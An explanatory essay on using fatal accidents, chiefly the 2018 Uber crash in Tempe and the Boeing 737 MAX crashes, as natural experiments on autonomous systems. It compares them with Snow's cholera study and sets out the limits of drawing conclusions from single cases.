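# Fatal accidents as natural experiments on autonomous systems, and the limits of the method

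## Why a fatal accident can be treated as a test

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task, such as driving, flying or picking out a target, without a person directing each step. When one is involved in a fatal accident, investigators try to reconstruct what the machine sensed, what it did and what the people around it were doing. Researchers, regulators and manufacturers then use the accident as evidence of how the system behaves. Most of this evidence comes from road vehicles, because partly automated cars travel among the public in large numbers, but aircraft and missile defence provide a few instructive cases. These accidents can be described as "natural experiments", a term from epidemiology and social science for situations in which circumstances, rather than a researcher, sort people into groups that can be compared. Whether a particular accident counts as a natural experiment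 depends on what one hopes to learn from it.

The machine's share of the driving also matters. Engineers rate automation in cars from 0 to 5 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 is an example. At Level 4, an automated driving system does all the driving, with no human as a fallback, within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. An example is a taxi that carries passengers around one part of a city with nobody at the wheel. Because a Level 2 system relies on a human supervisor, a death in a Level 2 car is evidence about the machine and the supervisor together, and it can be hard to tell which of them failed.

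### Snow's two water companies

The standard example of a natural experiment is John Snow's study of cholera in south London in 1854. Snow, a physician, thought people caught cholera by swallowing contaminated water, although the prevailing theory blamed bad air. Two private companies sold piped water in the same streets. During the 1849 epidemic, both drew it from parts of the Thames that carried London's sewage. In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its works upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept pumping at Battersea.

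When cholera came back in July 1854, Snow obtained the addresses of the dead and set about finding which company served each house. This was slow work. Tenants on weekly rents seldom knew, since a landlord who often lived at a distance paid the water rates. Snow took samples home in a small phial and added silver nitrate, which reacts with salt; the Battersea water held about forty times as much salt as the other, and he could tell the two apart at a glance. For the number of houses on each company's books he relied on a return made to Parliament. His result for the first seven weeks of the epidemic was this:

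| Water company | Houses supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 37 |

A gap of more than eight to one would be weak evidence about the water if the two companies' customers had differed in some other way, for instance if one company had supplied the poor and the other the rich. Snow's case therefore depends on his account of how each house got its water. Both companies had laid pipes down nearly every street and court in the shared districts. Owners or occupiers had chosen between them when the companies were competing for customers, and in many places a house had a different supplier from its next-door neighbours. Both companies supplied large and small houses. Most residents had no say in the choice and did not know whose water they drank. Snow also noted that in 1849, when both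 companies sold foul water, the shared districts suffered as badly as those that Southwark and Vauxhall served alone.

Snow's famous figures rely on a parliamentary return that gave only company totals. The 40,046 houses counted for Southwark and Vauxhall therefore include whole districts where the company had no competitor, and the argument about neighbouring houses does not apply there. Snow addressed this in a follow-up paper, *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, by estimating how many people each company served in each district. Overall, he put the deaths at 47.2 per 10,000 people for Southwark and Vauxhall and 5.7 for Lambeth. The gap remained in St George, Southwark, where the comparison is fairest because both companies sold water there, with rates of 53.5 and 8.4.

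Researchers disagree about how close to random the sorting of cases into groups must be before a study counts as a natural experiment. *Conceptualising Natural and Quasi Experiments in Public Health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rival definitions. The political scientist Thad Dunning reserves the term for cases where knowledge of how the groups formed gives a strong argument that the sorting was "as-if" random. The UK Medical Research Council has preferred a wider definition, because such randomness is very hard to prove. The newer British guidance, announced in the University of Glasgow's *New framework for natural experiments* (2025), is also wide and covers events or processes outside a researcher's control that divide a population into groups. By that standard almost any comparison of cars with and without some automated feature would qualify. The strict definition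 is more useful for crash data, because the sorting is nearly always the doubtful step. It requires that events outside the researcher's control decide, in a way close to random, which cases get the treatment. de Vocht and colleagues describe a study that doesn't meet this definition, about a fast-food chain that chose to print calorie counts on its menus. The chain's customers may differ from people who eat elsewhere in ways nobody measured. de Vocht and colleagues also repeat Dunning's warning that using the label loosely lends ordinary observational studies a "glow of experimental legitimacy".

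### Three uses of an accident

People who call a fatal accident a test may have any of three things in mind, and the evidence that each provides is different.

In the simplest case, a fatal accident serves as a stress test. Conditions push a system past what it can handle, it fails, and investigators find out how. Uber's test cars had driven one circuit in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one killed a pedestrian there in 2018. Investigators then learned, as Macrae (2022) recounts in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, that Uber had not designed the software to assign a goal to jaywalking pedestrians. One such failure is enough to refute a claim that a system always copes with some situation, but it gives almost no information about how often the system fails, since one death is compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

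Snow also investigated individual cases around the Broad Street pump in Soho, and popular accounts confuse this work with his comparison of water companies in south London. De Vocht and colleagues, for example, attach the pump's name to the south London study. *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) describes how Snow interviewed witnesses and consulted official records to connect particular deaths with water from Broad Street. At a nearby brewery he learned that the men mostly drank beer and had their own well, which would explain why they escaped cholera. Social scientists call this method process tracing. The investigator asks what traces a suspected cause should have left in a single case, then looks for them. This is respectable evidence and a good model for crash investigation, but its strength comes from how well the details fit the explanation, not from random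 sorting.

Engineers can also use fatal accidents involving human drivers to test an automated driver. In a method known as counterfactual simulation, they reconstruct a real crash on a computer and replace the human driver with the automated one. This gives the company test scenarios that it didn't invent. But every scenario is one in which a human crashed, so even if the automated driver avoids every crash, the test doesn't show how many it would cause on journeys that humans complete safely.

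Only a comparison between groups of accidents can be a natural experiment in the strict sense. Suppose a carmaker sends a new braking program first to cars with even serial numbers, to spread the load on its servers. For a few months half the fleet has the program, and the last digit of a serial number has no connection with the owner's age, caution or route to work. If one half then has markedly fewer deaths, the braking program is the obvious explanation, as the water supply was in Snow's study of cholera. Most real comparisons are further from this, because buyers decide whether to pay for a feature and drivers decide when to switch it on.

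People make mistakes when they confuse the different uses of crash evidence. For example, a commentator might estimate a failure rate from one well-documented crash, or a company might treat its system's success in replays of human drivers' crashes as proof that it would reduce road deaths.

### Why learn from deaths at all

The simplest argument for treating a fatal accident as a test is ethical. No review board would let a researcher have a pedestrian cross a dark road in front of an automated car to see whether it brakes. Test tracks use dummies and soft targets instead, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic. A researcher who studies an accident that has already happened puts nobody in danger.

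That argument applies to the researcher but not to the company. de Vocht and colleagues note that few ethical questions arise when researchers have no control over the intervention, but that these questions return as soon as researchers can influence it. An academic who reads crash files has no such influence, whereas a firm that puts an unfinished system on public roads decides where, when and with what supervision it runs. The people it passes on the street have not agreed to any of this. Macrae describes some of these deployments as experiments that place citizens at direct risk. The firm cannot avoid the standards for deliberate experiments by calling the resulting deaths natural experiments.

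Fatal accidents can also reveal failures that happen when people don't use a system as instructed. A test can't reveal these if every driver follows the manual. Drivers recruited for a test have usually read the instructions and know that someone is watching, while owners get bored and come to trust a system that has worked for months. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing its driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged with their hands on the wheel. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the car's design had let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

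Public roads also produce combinations of conditions that few test programmes would reach. If three independent conditions are each present on one mile in a thousand, all three coincide on one mile in a billion. A test fleet that covers a million miles has about one chance in a thousand of encountering that combination, while a million privately owned cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, will encounter it about ten times a year. Real hazards tend to cluster (darkness and tired drivers, for example), so such combinations are often less rare than this, but the larger fleet is still more likely to encounter them.

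Designers cannot test for what they have not imagined, as the sociologist John Downer argues in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), a study of Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, part of the cabin roof of that Boeing 737 tore away at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. Small fatigue cracks had joined up along a seam in the aircraft's skin. Engineers had expected any tear to stay small and release the cabin pressure safely. Boeing's tests had supported this expectation, but the tested airframes lacked the corrosion and failed bonding that the Aloha aircraft had developed over nineteen years. Downer argues that engineers have to rely on theory to judge which of the many differences between a test and real service matter. If the theory is wrong, the test will probably contain the same error, and repeating it will not help. He calls the resulting failures "epistemic accidents" because they come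 from a belief that engineers had good reason to hold until the accident happened. He thinks that no amount of care can eliminate them entirely, and that engineers learn more from them than from other accidents because they disprove something everybody took for granted.

The NTSB instead blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, which had failed to find the damage. The two accounts are compatible, since inspectors look hardest for the damage that they expect from theory. A more practical worry is that any manufacturer could use Downer's argument to call its accident unforeseeable. The argument does not fit Williston, because Dobbe classes a truck crossing the road among the predictable scenarios, which the designers should either have enabled the system to detect or have excluded from its working conditions. Before concluding that an accident revealed something nobody could have imagined, it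 is worth asking whether somebody had imagined it and left it untested.

### Learning from very few cases

Even an instructive accident is a single event, and organisations that handle dangerous technology have long had to cope with that. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when, in the words of its abstract, "history is not generous with experience". It reviews two strategies, which are to experience the rare event more richly, by drawing more observations from it, and to simulate experience, by working through events that did not happen but might have.

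Air crash investigation is a developed method of learning in detail from a single accident. Independent investigators have practised it since 1912, and Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, presents it as a model for investigating failures of AI systems. According to Macrae, crash investigators examine the organisation and the regulator as well as the broken part, and they leave blame to others. One crash may yield dozens of findings about design, training and oversight, but these all concern the same accident and are not equivalent to observations of dozens of accidents.

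March and colleagues also identify a tension between agreeing on what an event meant and interpreting it correctly. After a car crash, an insurer, a manufacturer and a police force can all readily agree on "driver error", but that interpretation may be wrong, or true but useless. Dobbe, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, connects the habit of blaming the driver with hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome look for what the operator did wrong and neglect to ask what would have seemed sensible at the time.

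Near accidents can provide more cases to study without anyone dying, and they are the strongest reason to doubt that learning requires deaths. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots send confidential reports of dangerous incidents. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. The warning never reached the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency took no corrective action until several accidents had occurred. The analysts already had the information, so the accidents mainly drew the attention of people with the power to act.

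### What an accident lacks

The basic objection to this approach is that an accident has no control group and no planned assignment. In a clinical trial, the researchers decide in advance who gets the drug, who gets the placebo and which outcome they will count. In an accident, nobody assigned the car to that road at that minute, and no matching car without the system met the same pedestrian. The investigator also chooses the question after seeing the outcome. De Vocht and colleagues recommend writing down the trial one would have run if it had been possible (the "target trial") and checking the available data against it point by point. With crash data, three of these points cause most of the problems.

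Exposure is the amount of driving or use, usually in miles, during which an accident could have happened. Ten deaths in a billion miles of driving is a rate of one per 100 million miles, while ten deaths in 50 million miles is a rate twenty times higher. Snow measured exposure by the number of houses each company supplied. His raw counts of 1,263 and 98 deaths differ by a factor of almost thirteen, but adjusting for the larger number of houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall reduces that factor by about a third. Researchers then compare the accident rate with a benchmark, the human accident rate, which has to describe similar driving.

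Selection bias is error that arises when the cases in the data differ systematically from those left out. Pilots who report an incident to the aviation reporting system gain limited immunity from penalties, so they have more reason to report when they may have broken a rule. Tamuz warns that, for reasons like this, a change in the number of reports is not a reliable sign of a change in safety.

Confounding is error caused by something that varies with whether the system is in use and also affects accidents. If drivers mostly switch on driver assistance on motorways, where nobody walks, there will be fewer pedestrian deaths per mile with the system on than with it off, even if the system does nothing to protect pedestrians. Snow avoided this problem because the two kinds of water ran down the same streets.

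A single accident has no comparison group, so investigators have to reason about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Sometimes that reasoning is very secure. A car that brakes hard from 40 miles an hour on a dry road stops in roughly 25 metres. If its log shows that the sensors detected a stationary obstacle at 60 metres and the computer never commanded braking, investigators can conclude that prompt braking would have prevented the collision. It is much harder to explain why the system was in that situation and whether it will be again. Perhaps the road was badly lit, the supervisor was looking down and the company had changed the software the week before. All of these came before the crash, but as Tamuz observes, it can be difficult to tell a precursor from a coincidence in a single accident.

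## What one investigated crash can show: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car struck and killed her. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, which it intended to eventually work at Level 4. The only person in the car was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

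The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's logs, video of the road and of the operator, phone records, tests at the site and the company's internal documents. Crash investigators seldom have this much evidence, so the doubts that remain help show the limits of studying a single case.

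### The last six seconds

Uber gave the investigators a playback of the car's sensor data, which they used to build a timeline. The car's main sensors were radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
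| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
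| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction.

The software predicted where an object would go from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road for several seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or as traffic in the neighbouring lane. It could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

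Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, although the car was capable of 0.92 g on that road. The software could not increase braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, but it recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

When avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software waited one second before acting, a delay Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to intervene, but the car did not alert the operator when the second began. If the limits still ruled out avoiding the collision afterwards, the software sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently. It would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

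The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, which allowed the two systems to work together.

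### From recordings to a probable cause

The firmest evidence is about the software and comes from the driving log. The log shows that the car followed the rules Uber's engineers had written about lost tracking history and delayed braking, so investigators did not have to assume a hidden fault. The system had also reported no sensor failures, and a mechanical inspection found nothing wrong with the car.

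The evidence about Vasquez came mainly from a camera facing her. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 per cent of the time. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The police counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018).

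It is less certain what Vasquez was looking at. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but the tablet's records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Green reports in *Death By Uber 1* that she gave a different explanation, saying she was only listening to the programme while she checked work messages on a second phone. The camera did not cover the place where investigators thought the personal phone had been, and the streaming records cannot show whether anyone was watching. So there is very strong evidence that she was looking away from the road, and good but circumstantial evidence of why.

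NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same time of night as the crash found that visibility was much better than in Uber's video of the road. In the video, Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her sooner. Phoenix New Times filmed there about a week after the crash and also recorded more light than Uber's video had. Technical experts who examined the Uber footage could not explain why it was so underexposed.

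The evidence about the company came from documents and interviews. Uber's testing group had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. In autumn 2017 the group had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did. Macrae adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed any defined set of track tests, and that staff who noticed a safety problem had no power to halt testing.

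These company failures are well documented, but they are less closely connected to the death than the software rules are. For example, the NTSB criticised Uber for neglecting its own drug-testing policy, but concluded that operator impairment had played no part in the crash. The neglected policy is therefore evidence of how Uber ran its test programme, but does not explain why Herzberg died.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It also listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.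 The report's 19 findings include the software's inability to recognise Herzberg, but the statement of cause does not.

### Could an attentive driver have avoided the crash?

Blaming the crash on inattention makes sense only if an attentive person would probably have avoided it. The Tempe police tried to establish this with an experiment. A few nights after the crash, one officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in the road in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The driver could see her from 637 feet. Because this driver knew what to look for, the police reduced the distance in three steps, to allow for an average driver, for surprise and for people with slower than average detection:

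637 feet × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 143 feet

At 44 mph, a car covers 143 feet in 2.2 seconds. The police assumed a normal reaction time of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds and concluded that the crash was avoidable.

Marc Green's *Death By Uber Part 2* disputes nearly every step. Green is a human-factors specialist who studies how people perceive and react, and he has appeared as an expert witness. His best point is that the police measured a situation that never occurred. The officer stood about 22 feet from the point of impact, but Herzberg reached that position only about 3.4 seconds before the collision, when the car was some 220 feet away. (Green gives 323 feet, but this is a slip, since his speed and time multiply to 222.) When the car was 637 feet away, she was probably still on the central reservation and may have been behind brush.

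Green prefers the NTSB's figure of 350 feet, which after the same three reductions leaves 79 feet, or about 1.2 seconds. He also argues that the reaction time should start only when the driver has noticed the pedestrian. Someone who walks into a car's path from the side stays at almost the same angle from the driver until the last half-second or so, and so attracts little attention. The police timed Vasquez's own reaction at half a second, but they measured to the impact, not to any action of hers. In *Death By Uber 3*, Green adds that people supervising an automated car perform worse than ordinary drivers, and that the police therefore applied the wrong standard. He concludes that most normal drivers would have hit Herzberg, and that Vasquez's looking away had "no effect on the outcome".

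Green is right about the officer's position, but his alternative of 350 feet is not a suitable starting point for the police's reductions. It is the distance between Herzberg and the car when the car's radar first detected her. NTSB investigators established that nothing blocked the view at that moment, but they did not find that 350 feet was the furthest distance from which a driver could see her.

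Herzberg could also have escaped if the car had only slowed down. Macrae repeats a police calculation that she would have been clear of it after walking another 2.1 feet, which would have taken her less than half a second. By a rough calculation, full braking from about one second before the original impact would have delayed the car by that much. A driver who noticed her 2.2 seconds before the impact would have had about 1.2 seconds to react, which is just enough for nearly everyone in the police's range of reaction times. A driver who noticed her only 1.2 seconds before the impact would have had about a fifth of a second, which is too little time to react.

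The disagreement therefore rests on a difference of about one second in when a typical driver would have noticed Herzberg. The NTSB did not rely on the police's reductions. It reasoned that a driver looking down the road would have had her in view 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car came out of a curve onto a straight stretch and she was just entering the next lane. It accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her before that, and estimated that a driver had two to four seconds to detect her and begin to respond. A driver can have someone in view without noticing them, so the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time is about as strong as the evidence permits. Green's claim that looking at the road would have made no difference goes beyond the evidence. No recording from that night can show when an attentive driver would have noticed her,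 because the only person in the car was looking elsewhere.

### Should the operator be the probable cause?

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green raises a second objection, which holds even if an attentive person could have avoided the crash. The NTSB itself wrote that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. By Green's count, Vasquez had completed 72 uneventful laps of the circuit before the crash. He argues that if her inattention was the predictable result of the job Uber gave her, an investigation that names it as the cause has stopped too early. He suspects that the NTSB chose inattention because it came last in time. But by that standard, Herzberg's walking into the car's lane and the software's failure to recognise her should have counted equally.

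In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the human operator protects the technology and its maker. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges.

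The best defense of the NTSB is that Vasquez's distraction was deliberate. Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and the video showed her placing one in the console before she set off. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road, which the NTSB called a clear example of deliberate distraction. Elish's argument would be easier to test with an operator who followed every rule and was blamed anyway. At Tempe, it is hard to tell whether the blame was misdirected or whether Vasquez deserved it but others did too.

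The NTSB also had reason to put less weight on the software, because developers expect an experimental system to fail. Public safety therefore depends on the safeguards around the system, and the operator was the last of these. The agency did not treat the crash as one person's mistake, and it addressed all six recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of state motor vehicle administrators.

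Green would rank the causes by who had the most time, knowledge and resources to prevent the death, which puts Uber and Herzberg at the top. His ranking is inconsistent because he explains Vasquez's behaviour by her circumstances but holds Herzberg responsible for hers, even though Herzberg's circumstances were also relevant. The central reservation had a brick feature that looked like a footpath, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. Signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing, but the city thought the bricks enough of a problem to replace them with rocks after the crash.

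Macrae avoids choosing a main cause. He collected 48 public reports on the crash, including investigation files, company documents and detailed journalism. He labelled every factor they described and grouped the labels into a smaller set of general patterns. The resulting framework has five domains of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. Investigators can use it to look for causes beyond the software and the driver. Macrae also notes that Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its licences for flouting the state's rules.

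Macrae built the framework from the Tempe crash, however, so testing it requires other accidents. It would also help to apply the framework to companies that have not had a serious crash, because a thorough search of almost any young company would probably find missing plans and neglected policies. A list of everything wrong at Uber therefore cannot show by itself which problems made a death more likely.

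### Why one case cannot rank the causes

The Tempe crash shows slightly more than that one failure was possible. It revealed a general weakness in the design, because the software followed fixed rules and would have discarded the tracking history of any pedestrian whose classification kept changing.

Ranking the causes is harder. Investigators had three re-creations of the crash in which the car used Volvo's braking system or newer software:

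- Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
- Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent the same model of car towards a moving dummy on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.
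- Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

The two simulations came from companies with an interest in the result. In its simulation, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was doing 43.8 mph a second and a half before the impact. Even so, the simulations and the track test together make it quite likely that Volvo's system would have saved Herzberg's life or at least greatly reduced the force of the impact.

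But these results do not rank the causes. Better software would probably have prevented the death, and so would Volvo's automatic braking. An attentive operator might have prevented it too, and it certainly would not have happened if the pedestrian had waited for the car to pass. When changing any one of several things would have prevented an accident, the accident gives no reason to call one of them the main cause. Green and the NTSB disagree partly because they use different standards for choosing a main cause, and more data from the crash would not settle which standard to adopt. An engineer with a limited budget would instead want to know how many other crashes each change would prevent, which depends on how often each problem occurs.

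### The 50,000 earlier circuits

Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 laps of 11.2 miles each, or roughly 560,000 miles in total. If the risk was the same on every lap, one death in 50,000 laps is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one death per 9,000 laps and one per 2 million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The actual uncertainty is even greater, because Uber had recently removed the second operator and was still developing the software.

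Comparing Uber with ordinary traffic on the same piece of road is unfair to Uber, because investigators chose that road only after somebody had died there. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on North Mill Avenue, which would be some 60 million trips in ten years, and the NTSB found no record of a pedestrian injured or killed near the crash site in the previous decade. Uber's one death in 50,000 laps looks far worse, but a fair comparison would have to include all the other roads on which Uber tested, where nobody had died.

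The earlier laps would be most useful for showing what usually happened in similar circumstances. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so cars with the same weakness had presumably encountered such people many times. The software may have tracked some of them correctly. In other cases it may have lost track of someone who was already out of the way, or an operator may have braked. The NTSB's report has no count of these outcomes. It does list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, but these gave little warning, because in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian.

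Without data from the uneventful laps, it is also difficult to say how much Vasquez's inattention added to the risk. She was looking away for about a third of her drive. If Uber's operators looked away during a third of all encounters with pedestrians, there would be a one-in-three chance of finding the operator looking away in a crash even if attention made no difference. If they looked away in only one encounter in a hundred, the same finding would be much stronger evidence that inattention was dangerous.

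Uber had some of the evidence needed to find out how other operators behaved. Its cars carried cameras that faced the operator, and operators who took control were supposed to mark on the tablet whether the situation had been critical. But supervisors seldom looked at the video. They caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber kept no record of how many checks it had made. Catching 18 in 20 checks would mean that almost everyone broke the rule, while 18 in 2,000 would make Vasquez unusual. Green's argument that any operator would have behaved as she did depends on how common the violations were.

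The same gap affects the judgement on Uber's software. Its engineers had introduced the one-second delay because they feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, which can also endanger people, for instance a driver following close behind. The crash shows the harm the delay could cause, but not how many needless emergency stops it had prevented. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

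## When the same kind of accident happens again

Investigators could not rank the causes of the Tempe crash, partly because they had only one such crash to study. When a similar accident follows, they can check whether they understood the earlier one.

An explanation of an accident usually comes with a remedy, and together they imply that applying the remedy will stop accidents of that kind, or at least make them much rarer. If another soon happens despite the remedy, either the explanation was wrong or the remedy was too weak. But if nobody had applied the remedy, the repeat is no evidence against it and may support the explanation, since the cause was still there.

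The less likely a remedy was supposed to make another accident, the more a repeat should reduce confidence in the remedy. Suppose a remedy that works would cut the chance of another accident in the next year from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure that it works, and then sees another accident within the year, should then be slightly less than 50 per cent sure. A year without an accident should raise her confidence only to about 94 per cent, because there was a 50 per cent chance of that even if the remedy didn't work.

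### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function, to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors reported too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reported angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

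On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute stretch. The crew countered all but the last few of these pushes before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same false reading, and landed safely. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem came back, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The two flights make an unusually close comparison, and the simple remedy seemed to be teaching every crew what this one had worked out. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)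 issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off.

On 3 December, the FAA analysed the remaining risk and predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if Boeing did not correct the design, according to FlightGlobal. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the rate as one crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended that decision to Congress by saying the agency had thought the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America.

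On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019) describes the FAA's forecast as covering the next few decades. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only a few hundred aircraft were in service that winter, so the fleet accumulated roughly 100 aircraft-years in the 14 weeks between the estimate and the Ethiopian crash. A rough calculation from the FAA's figures therefore puts the chance of a crash in that time at about 1 per cent.

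The estimate was much more likely to be too low than correct, although events with a 1 per cent chance do happen. Its weakest part was probably an assumption about pilots. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. The Columbian reports that an expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later recommended 13 changes to how the FAA assesses risk, but that the agency declined to discuss this analysis with the panel.

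The Ethiopian crew did disconnect the electric trim, which was the main step in the directive. By then MCAS had trimmed the aircraft nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim commands, which implies that the electric trim was back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the nose went down.

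The Ethiopian crash supported the explanation of the Lion Air crash but counted against the remedy, the FAA's directive. A false sensor reading had again set off MCAS, this time at a different airline, with another crew and a much larger sensor error of about 59 degrees. That made the Lion Air crash hard to blame on one airline's maintenance or one crew's mistakes. The directive did tell pilots to leave the switches off, but the FAA had relied on it to protect a whole fleet, so it had to work for ordinary crews who were struggling with the controls.

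Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing tested pilots' reactions by putting them in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, according to the NTSB. The pilots felt the controls grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the stabiliser to move, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects. On the two fatal flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

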